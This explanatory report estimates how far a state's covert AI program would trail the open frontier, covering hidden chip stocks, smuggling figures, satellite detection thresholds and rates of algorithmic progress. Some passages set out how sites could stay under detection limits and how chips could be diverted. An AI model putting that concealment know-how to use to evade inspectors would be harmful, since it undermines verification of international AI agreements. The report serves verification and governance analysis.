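# How far a covert AI program would lag the open frontier as algorithms and hardware improve

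## What does it mean for a covert AI program to lag the frontier?

A covert AI program is an AI development effort that its owners hide from other states or from the inspectors of an international agreement. The frontier is the most capable AI systems that openly operating developers have at a given date. A covert program would very probably trail the frontier, because hiding limits its compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. How far it would trail depends on how fast algorithms and chips improve, and also on what "lag" means, since the word can refer to at least three quantities.

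How far a covert program would lag affects whether governments can limit AI by limiting compute. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, calls controlling computing resources a central way to govern AI. Governments could, for example, set a compute threshold, a number of operations above which they monitor or ban a training run. A threshold works only as long as violators can do nothing dangerous with the compute that inspectors miss, and the same amount of compute can produce more capable AI every year.

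### Why secrecy costs compute

Developers produce a large AI model in a training run, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers as it processes a very large body of data. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, so working out 3.2 × 1.5 + 4 takes two. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which gave this debate its main terms.

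Training takes so many chips because it requires so many operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, ten thousand chips complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, while a hundred take almost eight years. GPT-4 is an old model, and the largest training runs have doubled in size about every six months since 2010, according to an estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite.

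Because developers own many kinds of chip, analysts convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak processing performance. A thousand chips with half the performance of an H100 count as 500 H100-equivalents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from the research institute Epoch AI, put the 2026 capacity of Colossus 2, a data center that Elon Musk's xAI built, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The leading sites in mid-2024 had 100,000.

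Sites of this size draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 at about 946, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego. Epoch compiles its database, *AI data centers* (2026), from satellite images and permits. If a private institute can follow these sites from public material, an intelligence service would be very unlikely to miss one.

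A covert program could instead scatter its chips over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many sites train a model as if they were one data center. They also warn that inspectors may struggle to find secret data centers. They therefore want inspectors to track the chips themselves, which come from a narrow supply chain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise want inspectors to rule out both hidden data centers and large, decentralized collections of chips. The smallest operation that concerns them is thousands of chips running for several months.

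Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for AI chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander writes that slow connections and small memories make consumer chips far less useful together than their raw performance suggests. Even with proper AI chips, he notes, the largest decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. He also cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. A covert program would therefore have to rely on AI chips it could divert or smuggle undetected, which on most estimates would be a small percentage of the world's stock at best.

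### How the same compute comes to do more

A small stock of chips becomes more useful as methods improve. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, due to better methods and data. At a rate of 3x a year, a capability that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. A steady rate is a simplification. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) note in the shorter version of their paper, published at the AI conference AAAI, that improvements usually arrive as separate innovations, so the compute needed actually falls in steps.

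Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a program spends 10²⁴ FLOP using algorithms nine times as efficient as those of two years ago, its effective compute relative to that baseline is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) uses a similar conversion, expressing the gain from an innovation as an equivalent amount of compute. It also separates innovations that help at any scale from those that help mostly in large runs, a distinction that matters a good deal to a program with few chips.

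Price-performance is the amount of computing power that one dollar of hardware buys. Based on the figure in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, an H100 provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, so a million dollars buys about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Pilz and colleagues report that price-performance doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Astral Codex Ten gives a 30% annual fall in the price of a FLOP, which is nearly the same pace. But a covert program may not be short of money, and cheaper chips help it only if it can still obtain them unnoticed.

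### Three quantities called "lag"

*Time to a fixed capability* is the number of years a covert program needs to reach the frontier's level at a stated date. If a program takes until 2031 to match the best open model of 2026, its time to that capability is five years, counted from 2026. The figure does not depend on what open developers have built by 2031.

*Lag behind a moving frontier* is the number of years since the frontier first reached the covert program's current capability. The AI developer Anthropic uses this idea when it writes that the United States and its allies could lock in a 12-to-24-month lead over Chinese developers by closing gaps in export controls.

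The *gap* is the difference between what the covert program and open developers can do at a given moment. Part of it is the quality of their models, which a lag in years measures poorly, because a year's lag matters little when systems barely change and a great deal when they go from failing at a task to doing it reliably. The rest is quantity. If one copy of a model occupies ten chips, an open developer with a million chips can run 100,000 copies, while a covert program with 10,000 chips can run 1,000, even if it has stolen the same model. Heim and Pilz note in a footnote to *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that a developer with more compute can run more copies, or run them faster.

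An invented example shows how these measures diverge. A covert program has one unit of training compute and never gets more. The frontier starts with 16 units and doubles its compute every year, as it did in earlier years. Algorithms become twice as efficient each year, and both sides get the full benefit.

| Year | Effective compute, frontier | Effective compute, covert program | Years until the program reaches the frontier's year-0 level | Years behind the moving frontier |
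|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

In year 4 the program matches the best system of year 0 without adding any chips. Over the same period its lag doubles from two years to four, and the frontier's advantage in effective compute grows from 16-fold to 256-fold. The fourth column is alarming if the concern is that the program will reach a particular capability. The last column gives reassurance that the program won't overtake everyone else, at least while the frontier keeps growing like this.

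### The access effect and the performance effect

The reasoning behind the table comes from Pilz and colleagues, who adapted it from a 2020 paper by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe on improvements in data efficiency. Pilz and colleagues asked how falling training costs affect the distribution of capabilities between rich and poor developers. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

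Their model has two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ represents the price-performance of hardware. That budget yields a performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ represents the efficiency of algorithms. Together they give *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), a curve of performance against investment. Both functions improve with time, which shifts the curve and has two effects. The access effect is that the investment needed to reach a given performance falls, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that the performance a given investment buys rises, which benefits the largest spenders too.

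Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three kinds of actor and a "Capability X" that appears once performance crosses some level. At first nobody has it. The largest investor gains it after one round of improvement, followed by a mid-sized company and finally an individual with a small budget. By then the largest investor has moved well beyond X. Heim and Pilz call the interval between the leader's discovery and the spread to others a "critical period", in which governments can prepare defenses. The access effect determines how long a covert program takes to reach a fixed capability, but because of the performance effect, the program may still lag the frontier when it gets there.

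The basic model makes three assumptions that may not hold when one of the actors is hiding. The first is that every actor's investment stays constant. Leading developers have raised theirs steeply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI tripled its data center power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Cheaper training may raise spending further. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* explains that if AI is what economists call a gross substitute for other goods, a fall in its cost draws a larger share of spending toward it. A program that has to stay small to stay hidden can't match these increases, so its lag grows.

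The model also assumes that all actors get the same improvements. Pilz and colleagues doubt this, because leading companies now publish little about their methods, and a covert program that cannot hire freely might miss more improvements than most. The last assumption, that actors have only the models they train themselves, instead overstates the lag, because a program can skip the training run by downloading an openly released model or stealing a secret one, though it still needs chips to run the copies.

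A more basic objection to the performance effect comes from a research brief by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, MIT IDE (2026). It argues that each additional dollar of training compute buys less improvement than the one before, so "meek" models, trained on modest budgets, will approach the best ones over time. Pilz and colleagues accept the mechanism. In their model, a ceiling on useful performance lets small actors catch up with leaders who have already reached it, as happened with handwritten digit recognition. If frontier models in general followed the same pattern, a covert program could remain years behind and still perform nearly as well. The small remaining difference would then matter mainly in direct contests, such as algorithmic trading, where a slight edge can take most of the reward.

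### A frontier that races on and a frontier that stops

The question arises in two quite different situations. In one, open developers keep advancing while a single program hides, for instance because a state under export controls wants to conceal what it has. Both effects then operate, as in the table, so the program gains old capabilities but falls further behind on new ones. Whether the growing lag is reassuring depends on the capability. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Where attack is that much easier than defense, the date on which the program gets the capability matters more than its distance from the leaders.

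In the other situation, an agreement freezes or slows open development while one party cheats. Scher and Thiergart expect attempts to get around such a ban to be covert, and they count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. A freeze stops the performance effect for the parties that comply, but the access effect continues for the one that cheats. The time to reach a fixed capability is then also the time to parity, after which the covert program leads. If the frontier in the table had stopped at year 0, the program would have matched it in year 4 and had twice its effective compute in year 5.

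That calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old pace and that the program gets the improvements. An agreement can try to change both. If algorithmic efficiency doubled only every two years, the same program would need eight years to catch up. The best-developed proposal of this kind is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a ceiling on capabilities that the two countries raise together at the same rate. It also describes the limit of any such deal, which is that once a dangerous AI can be trained on a university department's hardware, anyone could be hiding enough hardware to train one.

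A covert program's lag depends on how the open frontier rises under the ceiling, as well as how fast. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a reply on the team's behalf states that algorithms diffuse to covert projects and compute does not, and that the scenario therefore adds compute while heavily limiting algorithmic progress. The plan would also require companies to publish the research behind their models, which Astral Codex Ten presents as a protection against any one company or country gaining too much power. This requirement works against the limit on algorithmic progress, because a covert program can read whatever research the companies publish.

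## How much computing power could a covert program have, and do better chips help it?

Public estimates imply that a state could hide between a thousandth and a little over a hundredth of the world's AI chips from competent inspectors. Under the central estimates, the frontier would have about 67 to 200 times as much compute as the covert program, a multiple called the compute ratio (R). Evidence from chip smuggling suggests that R could be much smaller if enforcement is poor. Better chips could also reduce R, but only if the program can still get new ones.

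### How many chips a state could hide

The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project and concern Plan A, its US-Chinese scenario. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, so its numbers describe an agreement that the United States enforces well. Most of the figures in circulation are second-hand. They come from readers quoting the project's supplement on covert programs or from the team's replies to comments, and at first they seem to disagree.

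Astral Codex Ten reports that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. Sellers' customer records would lead them to most of the chips outside large, conspicuous data centers. Readers quote the supplement as estimating that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Readers also quote a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while the team says the scenario gives the covert program about 500,000.

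Most of the disagreement disappears when the figures are expressed as shares of the world's computing stock, which the team puts at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The median of 1.5 million is 0.75% of that, in the middle of the range, and the scenario's 500,000 is 0.25%, which is low but still within the range. The 1.5% in Astral Codex Ten is just above the top of the range, so it is better treated as a near-worst case than as a best guess. The team also notes that the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection, which may explain why the scenario uses a smaller one.

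In the scenario, about half of the 200 million chips go to AI research and development. R is those 100 million chips divided by the hidden stock.

| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Share of world stock | R |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (bottom of the range) | 0.1% | 500 |
| 500,000 (the scenario) | 0.25% | 200 |
| 1.5 million (median) | 0.75% | 67 |
| 2.8 million (top of the range) | 1.4% | 36 |

This calculation treats all open developers as a single developer. That is reasonable under Plan A, which would require companies to publish their research, but less reasonable in an ordinary race between firms that keep their methods secret. If five equal companies shared the 100 million chips, R against any one of them would be 40 for the scenario's program and 13 for the median one. On the other hand, R understates the handicap of a program that wastes some of its compute because it has to split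 its training across many small sites.

### What smuggling and missing chips suggest

Smugglers have already moved large numbers of AI chips in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, then scales up the total on the assumption that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume each one handles, which gives a median of 700,000. The medians agree fairly well, but both methods depend on guesses about transactions that nobody observed.

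The 660,000 made up about 3% of the world's stock, roughly twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. A covert program with 3% of the 2029 stock would have 6 million H100-equivalents, and R would fall to 17. The project assumes competent enforcement and inspectors with access to China, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. The smuggled chips also went to many buyers, so no single program could have collected them all secretly. Still, a reader who doubts that enforcement would improve much has reason to use a lower R than the scenario does.

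Smuggling on this scale leaves evidence. Public allegations, most still unproven in court, cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of that total, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. A program that needed half a million chips quickly would probably have to rely on a few large diversions like these, and investigators seem to be better at finding large diversions than small ones.

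Another check is to count the chips whose owners nobody has identified. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million (5% of the total) unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Since their estimate relies on public information, a government that could demand sellers' records should be able to lower the bound.

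### Where the chips would go

A covert program also has to house and power its chips. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot sites above that size by their cooling equipment. An image classifier they cite found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

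The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open-source analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites. But an owner who actively conceals a site may also be better at avoiding detection than the owners in the sample, who were not necessarily hiding theirs. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

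Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide individual clusters of 5,000 chips if it had the chips. About 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so some clusters could go into existing buildings. If the program used H100s, the scenario's stock would fill 100 such clusters and the median estimate's would fill 300. Each cluster might be hard to find, but a network of 300 needs many staff, deliveries and power connections, and a single informant could expose much of it.

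### How large the frontier is, and how fast it grows

The ratio depends on the frontier's training compute as well as the covert program's stock. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50 times the 10²⁵ mark that GPT-4 passed.

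Grok 4 dates from 2025. It probably still tops the list because companies are secretive about newer models, not because growth has stopped. If training compute kept growing 5x a year, the largest run of mid-2026 would be around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, could complete a run of that size in about 52 days, so the extrapolation is physically plausible. Growth in spending also supports it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, and each dollar also buys more computation than it did. But these companies use much of their compute to serve customers, so spending figures don't show the size of any particular training run.

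We shouldn't assume that the largest training runs will keep growing 5x a year until 2029. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5x a year. If both trends continued, the largest run would need about twice the share of the world's chips each year. By the start of 2029 it would reach about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, enough to occupy all 100 million research chips in the Plan A scenario for 40 days, and no single developer is likely to have all of those chips.

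The growth of the chip stock is therefore a better guide to how R will change over several years. To reach the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents, the present stock would have to grow roughly tenfold in about three years, or a little over 2x a year. That is somewhat slower than recent sales growth, so the estimate for open developers does not look too high. If their stock kept growing 2.5x a year while a covert program's stayed the same, an R of 200 would become 500 after one year and 1,250 after two.

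A hidden site could copy little of this growth, as the open side's electricity use shows. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the power needed to train frontier models has been doubling every year, and that the record power for a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Colossus 2 already draws nearly a hundred times as much power as a site at the edge of satellite detection.

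### What a hidden stock could train

To convert a stock of chips into a training run, multiply the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. For 10,000 H100s running for 100 days:

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A single site just small enough that satellites might miss it could therefore train a model with more than three times the 10²⁵ FLOP mark, though with only 7% of the compute used to train Grok 4. If the scenario's 500,000 H100-equivalents worked together without losses, they could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same period. At that rate, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in 29 days. The median program, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would have about as much compute as Colossus 2.

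A covert program in 2029 could therefore have as much compute as a leading developer had in 2025 or 2026, even with an R of 67 or 200. The danger of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would depend on the algorithms available then.

The ratio could also be smaller than R for a single run, because open developers divide their research compute among experiments and several models. If the largest open run of 2029 used a tenth of all research chips, and the scenario's covert program used all its chips for one run of the same length, the open run would be only 20 times larger. The covert program would then have no chips left for experiments until the run ended.

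### Why cheaper chips may not help

Price-performance has improved somewhat faster in recent years than it did before 2021. Epoch AI measured growth of about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025 after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%), which is a doubling every 1.7 years. The improvement came in spurts. The average is weighted toward Nvidia's relatively expensive hardware, which accounted for most of the spending.

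A state that wants a covert program can probably afford one at today's prices. The Supermicro case involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents worth $2.5 billion, or roughly $18,000 each. At that price, 500,000 of them would cost about $9 billion, and perhaps twice as much on the gray market. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Halving the price of a chip would save the state money but would not make the purchase easier to hide.

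Access is the harder problem, because so few companies make the parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that governments could stop production if tracking failed. They also consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible for now. If they are right, falling prices after an agreement would help only the developers who can buy openly, and R would rise.

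### Why efficient chips are easier to hide

Performance per watt matters more for concealment, because a site's power draw and cooling equipment can reveal it. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips has doubled every two years. A site limited to 10 megawatts can run about 10,000 H100s. If the trend continues, the chips on sale in five years could give the same site the computing power of 54,000 H100s with no increase in power or heat.

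A program could also use the improvement in energy efficiency to shrink its sites. After five years, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 1.9 megawatts. After just under seven, they would need one megawatt, and the site would be as inconspicuous as one with 1,000 H100s is today. A fall in price alone would not make a site less conspicuous, because a cheaper chip that draws the same power produces the same heat.

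More powerful chips also make compute easier to smuggle, since fewer are needed for the same amount. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips smuggled to China rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000. Their combined computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, as smugglers turned to Nvidia's newer B200 and B300.

All of these gains depend on new hardware. An H100 hidden in 2026 will do no more work per watt in 2033 than it did in 2026, and it may have failed by then.

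### What happens to a hidden stock over ten years

There is little public evidence on how long AI chips physically last. The think tank IFP observes that earlier generations were used for frontier training for about four years. As of December 2025, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was still the main hardware in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters. But these figures reflect how long developers find a chip worth using when they can buy better ones. A covert program without that option would run its chips until they broke, and it could keep spares or strip dead machines for parts.

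One critic of the worry about covert programs has argued that most chips fail after about five years of use, which would badly damage a program that could not replace them. The table below makes a slightly milder assumption, that half of the surviving chips fail every five years, or about 13% a year. It starts from the scenario's 500,000 H100-equivalents and compares a stock that never fails, one that decays, and one that receives a trickle of new chips. Each year's new chips draw as much power as a tenth of the original stock. The table shows the trickle with and without the 40% annual gain in efficiency, to separate the effect of better chips from that of replacement alone. For R, it assumes that an agreement holds the open side at 100 million.

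| Case | Stock after 5 years | Stock after 10 years | R after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock, no failures | 500,000 | 500,000 | 200 |
| Decaying stock, no new chips | 250,000 | 125,000 | 800 |
| Decaying stock, trickle of chips that never improve | 443,000 | 415,000 | 241 |
| Decaying stock, trickle of chips that improve 40% a year | 895,000 | 3.9 million | 26 |

The trickle of new chips does little more than replace losses if chips don't improve. With better chips, the stock grows almost eightfold in ten years while its total power draw falls by about a sixth, so the program becomes more capable and slightly easier to hide. The assumed trickle is 70,000 H100-equivalents in its first year, about a seventh of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved to China in 2025, but an agreement that tracked every new chip should make smuggling much harder.

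None of this would let a covert program keep up with a growing frontier. If the open stock grew 2.5x a year, R would rise from 200 to almost 20,000 after five years if the covert stock stayed fixed, to about 39,000 if it decayed, and to about 11,000 even if the program had a small, steady supply of improving chips.

The trickle of new chips matters most when an agreement freezes the open side. Over ten years it lowers R from 200 to 26, whereas starting with the median estimate of 1.5 million chips instead of 500,000 lowers R only to 67. Ten years is relevant because Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects a covert program to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If an agreement is meant to last that long, inspectors may accomplish more by stopping new chips from leaking than by cutting the initial hidden stock by two-thirds.

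## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

A covert program that can't add chips can still gain from better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Published estimates of this reduction run from 1.6x to 60x a year. Over two years, the lowest rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6, and the highest by a factor of 3,600. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. For a program that wants to reproduce what others have already built, the best estimate is probably around 10x a year, though 3x or 30x would not be surprising.

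### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement in AI systems came from larger training runs and credit the remainder to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that added labor and capital don't explain. Any error in the rest of the calculation changes the remainder. For example, if researchers overestimate the contribution of compute, they will credit too little of the improvement to algorithms.

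They also have to choose which kind of progress to measure. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that a developer has already achieved. Release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute are enough to calculate it.

Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods improve the most capable systems. Measuring it requires knowing what the leading developers of 2020, for example, would have built with today's compute. Researchers estimate this by training small models with old methods and extrapolating.

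Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draws this distinction in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He suggests that catching up may be faster because imitators can use the leader's model to generate training data and already know the goal is achievable. A covert program has both advantages while it reproduces existing capabilities, so the time it needs to reach a given capability depends on the catch-up rate. If open development stopped and the program caught up, it would have no better model to copy and would probably advance at closer to the frontier rate.

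### The record from 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. The models had scores on standard collections of text from Wikipedia and the older Penn Treebank. These scores reflect a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word.

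The study covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and to the amount of data it learned from. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took a standard scaling law and added the passage of time. In slightly simplified notation, their preferred version is:

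L = A / (N·eᵍᵗ)ᵅ + B / (D·eʰᵗ)ᵝ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), D is the amount of training data, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The constants A, B, α and β describe how the loss falls as models and data sets grow. The constants g and h are the yearly rates at which developers get more out of each parameter and each piece of data. A newer model therefore performs like an older one with more parameters and more data. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the saving in compute grows at the rate g + h.

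The researchers chose the values that best matched the 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7x reduction a year, usually rounded to 3x, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an official assessment of the evidence, relies on a 2024 study for its figure of 2–6x.

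The true uncertainty is probably larger. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested about 90 versions of their formula, and pooling results from the ten that predicted best widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The short end is equivalent to 256x a year. A later review by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives an interval of 1.5x to 64x for the same study, after an update to its data.

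The intervals are this wide partly because training runs grew while methods improved, so the data rarely show one changing without the other. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Ho concedes in the review that this is false and that the error could be large in either direction.

One of the larger steps was the transformer, a design introduced in 2017 that now dominates language modeling. By itself it cut the compute needed about 7-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The estimated trend implies that the compute needed fell 22,000-fold in total between 2014 and 2023, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues caution that they never observed a fall of that size directly.

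A rate of 3x a year is probably too low for a covert program today. The study ends in 2023 and omits post-training, which has since become a major source of improvement. According to Epoch AI's review, early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought a gain of roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests.

### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Predicting text from Wikipedia is a poor test of what current systems can do. Harder tests, known as benchmarks, each cover only a short period, because weak models all score near zero on them and strong models reach nearly full marks within a year or two.

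Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by linking benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. If GPT-4 has taken both an easy test and a hard one, its two results help to show how much harder the second test is. The hard test can then place newer models that never took the easy one. The team used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and described each score with one equation:

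score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100%, and α determines how steeply the score rises with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

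The team separated the effect of algorithms from that of compute by assuming that capability follows C = k·log(F) + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the benefit from adding more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they needed groups of models that differed in compute but shared the same methods. They had enough data for only three such groups, each with four models from Meta's Llama series.

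With the average k of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The exponent makes this result very sensitive to k. The estimate is 5x a year using the first Llama family and 4x using the second, but 20x using Llama 3.1, which has a lower k. A lower k means that extra compute brought less benefit, so better methods must have contributed more. With each family's statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from 1x (no progress) to 50x a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs so much. They are suspicious of it but found no strong reason to exclude it.

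Other methods gave different estimates from the same data. When the team estimated k from all models with known compute, the estimate of progress was lower, between 2.7x and 3.5x. They expect this method to underestimate progress, because newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so it attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. A regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20x, with an interval of 7x to 40x. Direct comparisons between models of similar capability gave a median of 10x, with individual results from 2x to 400x.

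The figure of 6x is therefore a reasonable middle value from a method that depends heavily on twelve models from one company.

### Following the cheapest model at each level

Scher thinks direct comparison is the better way to measure catch-up. For models released between 2023 and 2025, he combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He set a threshold at every five points on the index. For each threshold, he identified the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. A line through those models gives the yearly rate of decline in the compute needed to reach that threshold.

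His weighted average of the lines was 57x a year, which he rounds to 60x. The median was 16x. He chose the weights using his own judgment, favoring thresholds with more models. Rates for the nine thresholds he gave any weight ranged from 9x to 30,000x.

The 45-point threshold explains much of the difference between the average and the median. Its line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold, probably with far less compute. The line counts the whole difference as progress, although developers did not make that much progress in a week. Without this threshold, the weighted average would be about 25x.

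Scher recognizes that single models can distort the result. An early version of his analysis gave 200x because the compute estimates for a couple of models were wrong. He forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x, so he doesn't treat the headline number as his best guess either.

As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and performed better. A tenfold fall in that time is about 40x a year. But the newer model costs more to run because it writes much longer answers.

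### The dispute over the 60x estimate

One critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were the main cause of the result, since their developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without these two models, the average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim. The median is still the safer figure, because extreme lines barely affect it.

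The data also leave out many proprietary models whose training compute is unknown. For instance, OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. If it did use less, the line for that level should start lower and fall less steeply.

Another objection is that newer models may do well because their developers trained them for the tests, or because test questions leaked into their training data. Either would make later models look more efficient than they are, and Scher accepts both as important limitations. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing benchmarks on which AI companies publish results with those on which they don't. Models appeared more capable on the first group, by the equivalent of two or three months of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that training for the test inflates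 the estimates somewhat but does not account for most of the measured gain.

Reasoning models are harder to account for because they score higher partly by doing more computation for each answer, so training compute no longer captures all the compute a capability requires. Scher replies that reasoning is an algorithmic improvement, just as the transformer was. He adds that running costs are small for many dangerous uses, citing a study in which AI systems produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic responds that running costs do matter at the frontier of economically useful tasks. They could matter even more to a covert program that is short of chips.

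The two sides also differ over distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example in Epoch AI's review, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because figures like this 3% don't include the compute used to train the larger model.

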